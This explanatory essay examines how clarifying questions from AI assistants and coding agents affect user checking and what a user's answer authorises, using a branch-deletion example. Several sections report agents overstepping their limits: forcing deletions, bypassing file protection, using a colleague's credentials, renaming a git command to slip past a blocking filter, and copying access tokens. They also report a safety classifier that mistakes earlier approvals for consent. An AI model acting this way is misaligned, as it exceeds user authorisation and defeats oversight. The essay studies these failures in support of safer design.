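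A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence of having understood it. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies, "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she answers no. They both have reason to believe that she understood the question only after she gives that answer.

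In conversation, people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just the absence of complaints. A nod, an "uh huh" or continued attention provides some. A fitting reply is particularly good evidence, because someone who answers a question sensibly has probably understood it.

The speaker and listener move on once they both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", because they try to keep their combined effort to a minimum.

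Participants buying a smart lock go through much the same steps. The assistant asks who should fit the lock, the participant picks an option, and the assistant recommends that option. The participant then has good evidence that the assistant understood the answer, and can feel that the matter is settled.

But grounding establishes that someone has been understood, not that what follows is correct. In another of Clark and Brennan's examples, one person reads out a book's identification number, "F six two", and the other repeats it. The repetition shows that the second person heard the number correctly, but the exchange would be the same if the first person were looking at the wrong book.

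A structured question may provide less evidence of understanding than it seems to. In the book example, the listener had to hear the number correctly to repeat it. When an agent reports that it deleted "Merged, local only" branches, it is repeating a label it wrote itself. This confirms which option the user chose, but not that the agent and the user mean the same thing by "merged".

Participants' ratings on seven-point scales fit this explanation. After answering questions, they felt more strongly that the assistant understood what mattered to them (5.4 versus 4.9) and were more satisfied with it (5.3 versus 4.9). They also felt less need to double-check (5.1 versus 5.7) and reported fewer things to keep track of.

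Trust in the assistant did not differ reliably between the groups. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that people felt the particular task was under control, rather than thinking more highly of the assistant. However, 81% of those who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more, so the finding on trust seems less secure than the others.

### When the response looks right

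The other explanation is that the response's content made people relax. Someone who wants to fit the lock themselves may see a paragraph recommending that, think it looks right, and skim the rest. If the paragraph recommends the wrong kind of installation, they have a reason to read more slowly and may then notice the delivery date.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because paragraphs on matters the assistant had asked about always followed the participant's choice, while the others followed a random one. Zheng and colleagues think both explanations probably apply. They suggest that the match with people's preferences may largely explain where the extra acceptance occurred, while the feeling that things were settled may explain why people made less effort across the whole response.

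A further experiment could separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of reading a paragraph that matches one's preference. Researchers would record everyone's preferences about a decision a week beforehand, and the assistant would then ask only some people about it. Within each group, half would receive a paragraph that matched their recorded preference and half one that didn't, and some of the paragraphs would contain a fault. If matching alone made people careless, even those who weren't asked would miss more faults in matching paragraphs than in non-matching ones.

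If users check less because the output matches their preferences, an agent that remembers those preferences from earlier work could have the same effect without asking any questions. If they check less because they answered questions, the effect should occur only when the agent asks.

### What the result means for coding agents

The experiment compared structured questions with no questions and had no free-text condition, so the effect it found could come from asking questions at all rather than from their structure. Both explanations would apply equally to someone who typed "I'll fit it myself" and then read a response that agreed. Typing takes more effort, which might strengthen the feeling that the matter was settled, but it might also lead people to mention the deadline again. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

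The setting also differed from that of a coding agent. Participants sent a prewritten request about somebody else's cat and had no lock to install, whereas a user who asks an agent to clean up branches may lose their own work. The assistant only gave advice, so accepting a faulty plan caused no immediate harm. A coding agent may already have acted by the time the user reads its report. Two-thirds of the responses contained a fault, and all the faults were visible on one screen, while a coding agent's mistake may be hard to spot in a long list of changes.

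Participants probably also checked more than people normally do, because they were told to. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 replies from real chatbot conversations, each following an answer the user could have checked. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on. These figures miss people who checked elsewhere without saying so and people who never replied, and the study didn't cover clarifying questions. Researchers could use similar records to compare replies to answers that followed a clarifying question with replies to answers that didn't.

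Even at face value, the results don't show that agents should stop asking. People accepted 39% of faulty responses when the agent asked no questions and 52% when it did. Since 0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75, asking would leave fewer accepted faults if it prevented more than a quarter of faulty responses. In the invented branch example, a list with an "Other" field cut misunderstandings from 50% to less than 12%, a reduction of more than three quarters.

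Asking looks less worthwhile if most of an agent's faults resemble the late bracket, which no question about preferences would have prevented. The result would then fit the user's wishes better, but the user would miss more of the remaining faults.

### Remedies for reduced checking

Zheng and colleagues suggest three remedies, none of which they tested. The assistant could show what the user's answers settled and what they didn't. For the smart lock, it might write:

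> You chose to fit the lock yourself. I have not checked this plan against your one-week deadline.

The researchers warn against simply marking a whole topic as "covered", which could make people even less likely to look at it.

The assistant knows which parts of its response its questions were about, so it could also check those parts more thoroughly itself. This would take none of the user's time. It should work well for catching a conflict, such as a two-week delivery time and a one-week deadline, but less well for catching a requirement the assistant has misread, because it may misread it again.

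Their remaining suggestion is to make users look again, for example by asking them to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements. Asking only "Does this look right?" would probably not be enough, because people readily approve permission prompts out of habit.

Researchers call designs of this last kind cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt people, or make them do something first, so that they think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but a quarter of them were to replace the wrong ingredient.

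Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient to replace as follows:

| Condition | Followed the AI | Chose correctly | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 26% |
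| No AI | – | 49% | 51% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy, so it presumably made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right.

The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to perform with it, so a developer who chose between designs by asking users which they preferred could pick one that leads to more mistakes.

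A more recent experiment comes closer to how agents work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's plan for each of five writing tasks, along with a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgement, people received one of four treatments:

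- a prompt to identify what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan, by choosing from a list or typing their own answer,
- a prompt to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed,
- both prompts, or
- a button to proceed.

The prompt about assumptions is in effect a structured question about what the AI has taken for granted. People who saw it accepted faulty work least often. Their rate was reliably lower than with the "what if" prompt, but not reliably lower than with no prompt.

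In the raw figures, participants who saw the assumptions prompt gave the most accurate feedback. But when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the prompt was associated with 55% lower odds of an accurate judgement than no prompt, so it is unclear whether it helps at all. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, although those who saw it accepted faulty work most often.

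In this experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the list of assumptions, so users would have to add any that it missed. The same is true when an agent reports its own assumptions.

Questions about the reasoning, rather than the user's wishes, can also encourage checking. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People recognised flawed statements more often when an AI phrased its feedback as questions than when it explained its reasoning or gave no feedback. However, the AI was always right, so its questions pointed people towards a real flaw.

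Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends questions of this kind alongside AI output. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with the system's users.

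## What the agent treats as settled after an answer, or without one

The agent has to decide how much the user's answer allowed before the user can review the finished work. Suppose the user picks option B from the branch list, which covers merged branches on both the machine and the server. That settles which branches the user means, but not what the agent may do when one is hard to delete.

### What choosing B leaves open

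Git, the program that tracks the branches, blocks an ordinary deletion when it can't confirm that the branch's work is in the main version. It can block the deletion of a finished branch too, for example when a programmer combined the branch's changes into one new commit while merging. A forced deletion skips this check. The server may also block the deletion if an administrator has protected the branch, but an agent with enough access could turn that protection off.

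| What the agent might do next | Does choosing B cover it? |
|---|---|
| Delete the merged branches on the machine | Yes |
| Delete their copies on the server | Yes |
| Force the deletion of a branch that Git reports as unmerged | No |
| Switch off the protection of a branch on the server | No |
| Use a colleague's login after the server rejects its own | No |

The user would not have authorized the last three steps, even though they serve the user's aim. The forced deletion is the most debatable, because the user would probably agree to it if the agent can show that the branch's changes are in the main version. But the user chose B without knowing that Git would block the deletion, so the agent should report this and ask before forcing it.

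Agents seem to stay within scope more often when the prompt declares what the user has authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt included this declaration. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 0.0% of runs with the declaration and 17.1% of runs without it. The researchers conclude that an agent given a declaration follows the text instead of working out the boundary for itself.

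An option's description could serve as such a declaration, for instance "deletes nothing that Git reports as unmerged". But the agent writes the descriptions, so it would have to foresee the obstacle. It is also unclear whether agents respect a limit in an option they wrote as reliably as one in the user's request.

### Tests of agents that go too far

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested agents in situations much like the last rows of the table. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a language model write what came next, including the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. The agent under test replied for up to three exchanges, and another model judged only what it did after the cut. There were three scenarios:

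- **Locked file:** the agent has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only, and could remove the protection.
- **Colleague's credentials:** the agent's login fails when it tries to publish its work, and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file.
- **Only questions:** the user asks "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code is slow, and never asks for a change.

The test comprised 900 runs across three agents. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the file protection most often, and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the colleague's login most often. Kimi K3 treated a question as an instruction about twice as often as the next-highest model. If a user replies to the branch question with "why are there so many on the server?", an agent could likewise take that as an instruction.

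About seven in ten runs were harmless, getting the lowest possible score for overstepping. The rates depended mainly on the scenario. Agents used the colleague's login in only 1–6% of runs, while the highest rate for any combination of scenario and model was 94%. When the researchers added an explicit ban on bypassing file protection to the project's instructions, two of the agents stopped doing it altogether, but Kimi K3 did not.

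Developers have seen similar behaviour in their own monitoring. Lim and Neo quote Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5, which describes rare attempts to bypass restrictions. In one, the model renamed the git command to get past a filter that blocked it. In a case from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a user had asked only to keep a job running, and the model copied access tokens to another computer to restart the job.

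Other benchmarks test whether agents get permission at the right time. In Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney's *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents help simulated patients obtain care, and a program checks each action when the agent takes it. For example, an agent must have the patient's consent before it sends records to a clinic. Across fourteen models, agents fully completed their tasks in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 164 of those 921 runs, the agent acted at least once without a permission it needed.

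That total doesn't distinguish agents that never asked from agents that relied on consent for something else. It may also reflect ignorance of the procedure more than recklessness. When the researchers gave two of the models a verified sequence of steps, the share of fully valid runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other.

Agents can also act before they ask. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the right first move on an ambiguous task was to ask which of several things the user meant. In 192 of 495 runs (38.8%), the agent changed something first, and no wording or list of options in a later question could have prevented that change.

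### When one approval passes for another

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, that is almost identical to the branch example. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode's classifier, the program that decides permission requests for the user, should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

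The classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and the classifier allowed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something earlier in the session as consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request) without mentioning force-pushing, which can overwrite the history colleagues share. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action before. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence" and has not found a change to the classifier's prompt that fixes the problem without doing more harm than good.

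The sample is small, and these are the classifier's errors rather than the agent's. Still, the answer to a structured question could easily cause the same error. "Merged, local and server" is short and explicit, and it mentions the server, so a program checking for consent to a forced deletion on the server might accept it as consent.

The classifier might also not see the user's answer. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes Claude's own messages and the output of tools so that neither can lead the classifier to a bad decision. A user's choice from a menu reaches Claude through a tool, and Anthropic does not explain in its description how the classifier treats that choice. If the classifier can't see it, it may block a deletion that the user has just selected.

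### How often Claude Code asks, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of when a coding agent stops to consult its user. It compares how often Claude asks for clarification with how often people interrupt it, using 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Both become more common as tasks get more complex, but Claude's questions increase faster. Claude asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

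Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software company's blog post, puts the rates on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns for clarification and 7.1% for interruptions. Anthropic's text doesn't state these two figures, although they are consistent with its description of the trend. It does state the reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
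|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before taking an action | 11% |

Claude analysed each pause along with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons for pausing. The researchers then merged some groups and edited their names. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they couldn't check by hand whether a particular pause was necessary.

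The categories also cover more than clarifying questions. Only the first and third rows, 48% of the stops, are clearly about what the user wants, and some stops in the first row must concern technical methods the user has no preference about. The last row is permission requests.

How often an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks the right questions. Suppose two agents each receive 100 requests, 20 of which have a gap that matters, and each asks a question in 16% of cases. One asks about 16 of the 20 gaps, while the other asks about 16 requests that were already clear and guesses at all 20 gaps. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

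In 32% of interruptions, users gave as their reason that they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, which hints at what Claude missed. Claude could have asked about some of this, but some of it probably concerned mistakes nobody could have foreseen.

A better study would take a random sample of sessions, including those where Claude didn't ask, and have users mark which decisions they would have wanted to make themselves. Researchers could then count the unnecessary questions and the missing ones.

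### Questions that nobody answers

An agent may also get no answer, because the user dismisses the question, leaves it on the screen, or was never there. Coding agents have handled this in different ways, and some have changed their approach between releases.

According to Anthropic's developer guide, if an application lets the user dismiss Claude's questions with a general reply, Claude receives that reply after the words "The user responded", without a list of answers. This is sensible because the agent can see that the user hasn't chosen any of the options.

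Leaving the question on the screen has caused more trouble. *make claude code wait for your answer again* criticizes Claude Code for making the decision itself after only a short countdown. According to Anthropic's release notes, questions no longer continue automatically by default. Users can still turn on a timer of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. In *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, Tsukuboshi (2026) explains that automatic continuation is appealing because work otherwise stops whenever the user steps away from the computer.

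A user of the code editor Cursor reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a thread on the company's forum, that when the timer on a question ran out, the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The panel stayed open, but answers submitted after that had no effect. A Cursor employee replied that recent versions wait for as long as necessary. The user then tried three cases on a June 2026 version: touching nothing, typing part of an answer under "Other", and selecting an option without confirming it. The timer ran out in all three, and the employee passed the results to the engineers.

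The error in the message matters because a user who skips a question has arguably left the decision to the agent, while one who is halfway through typing an answer has not. OrchestKit's *ask fallback*, documentation for a Claude Code add-on, describes a similar error, in which an intermittent fault returned "User declined to answer questions" and the task that had asked them stopped. Stopping is the safer response, but the program had still recorded a decision that the user may not have made.

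Sometimes there is no user, as when another program starts the agent overnight. In June 2026, the developer sahrizvi (2026) described a question in a tool based on OpenCode that waited for a click nobody could make. From outside, the agent looked as if it had crashed. The proposed fix detects that no person is present and supplies an automatic answer, chosen cautiously by default. In a related case, Claude Code ends the process if the classifier keeps blocking the agent's actions and there is no screen on which to ask a person.

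An assumption can look like an instruction when the main agent passes it to a subagent. The subagent receives the main agent's request in place of the user's message, so everything in the request appears authorised. Suppose the main agent gets no answer, assumes B and tells a subagent to "delete the merged branches here and on the server". The request doesn't show that the user never chose B, and the subagent can't use the question tool to ask. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the request before the main agent hands it over.

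### What an agent can infer from silence

If the timer runs out, A keeps the probability of 0.5 it had before the agent asked only if users are equally likely to run out of time whatever they want. Otherwise, falling back on the option that was most likely before the question may not be harmless.

Users who mean D have to type their answer, which takes longer than pressing a key. Suppose that 5% of the users who mean A, B or C fail to answer before the timer runs out, compared with 40% of those who mean D. The share of all users who run out of time is then

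0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.0425 + 0.06 = 0.1025.

Of these users, 0.06 / 0.1025, or 59%, mean D, and 0.025 / 0.1025, or 24%, mean A. The rates are invented, but whenever users take longer to give an unlisted answer, silence is evidence that the list was incomplete, and the agent's top option is less likely to be right than it was before the agent asked.

The early-2026 instructions for Codex told the model to go ahead with its recommended option if the user didn't answer. That choice is the model's guess, but it can later look like the user's consent because the record contains a question, a list of options and a selected option. A fairer record would be "No answer; I assumed merged, local only". The agent could also take only steps it can reverse and leave the server alone until the user returns.

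### Permission prompts and the 93% figure

An approved permission request at least shows that a person pressed a key. But Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests, and that people who see too many stop paying close attention. By August 2026, the acceptance rate had risen to the 97% mentioned earlier.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

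Since 86.4% of the testers approved the dangerous command, approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Even if people approved every safe command, an approval would multiply the odds of safety by only 1 / 0.864, or about 1.16. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. The company also published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

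People seem to take more care over some other dialogs. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, although plans may also deserve rejection more often than single commands. Like a plan, a clarifying question concerns what the agent should do. It has no "yes" option, but a user can still choose the first option by reflex, and Anthropic's published figures don't show how often people do.

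Many users see few permission requests. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The most experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Without manual approval, the agent's reading of an earlier answer matters more, because the agent won't ask before it deletes particular branches. The user would have to notice a misreading while the agent was working.

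### What developers say about asking and scope

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It regards this training as a supplement to permission systems, not a replacement. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude is told to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.

OpenAI's developer guides put more weight on continuing than Anthropic's advice does, but both would lead to much the same behaviour after a user picks B. Under OpenAI's guides, the agent should stop before forcing a deletion because that step is destructive. Under the rule in Anthropic's classifier, forcing the deletion is unauthorised because the agent, not the user, chose to do it. Both also allow small, reversible steps. Anthropic, for example, lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the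 classifier, since the user can review and undo those changes.

The advice is harder to apply when the agent doesn't realise it is making a choice. An agent that takes "local and server" to include a second server, used for backups, may not notice that this is an assumption, and so may not state it or check whether the user meant to include that server.

### Whether the question's format affects unsanctioned actions

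No published study appears to have measured whether agents take more unauthorized actions after a structured question than after a free-text one. Zheng and colleagues kept the number and format of questions fixed and left other designs to future research. Ji and colleagues counted how often agents overstepped under vague instructions but did not compare question formats.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research, summarises the nearest comparison, which covers roughly 7,500 runs on harmless tasks. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before it continues. However, asking before continuing is closer to asking for permission than to asking what the user wants, and the products differ in many other ways.

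Multiple-choice questions could make an agent either more or less likely to go beyond what the user meant to approve. A person typing an answer may add a limit that no option mentions, such as "but don't force anything". But an option can state its limits precisely, while a typed reply such as "yes, the server ones too" leaves the agent more room to interpret it broadly.

To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to answer the branch question in one format or the other, make Git refuse one of the deletions, and count how often the agent forced that deletion. They would need to compare answers that contained the same information. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the agent had treated a menu choice differently or had received fewer instructions.
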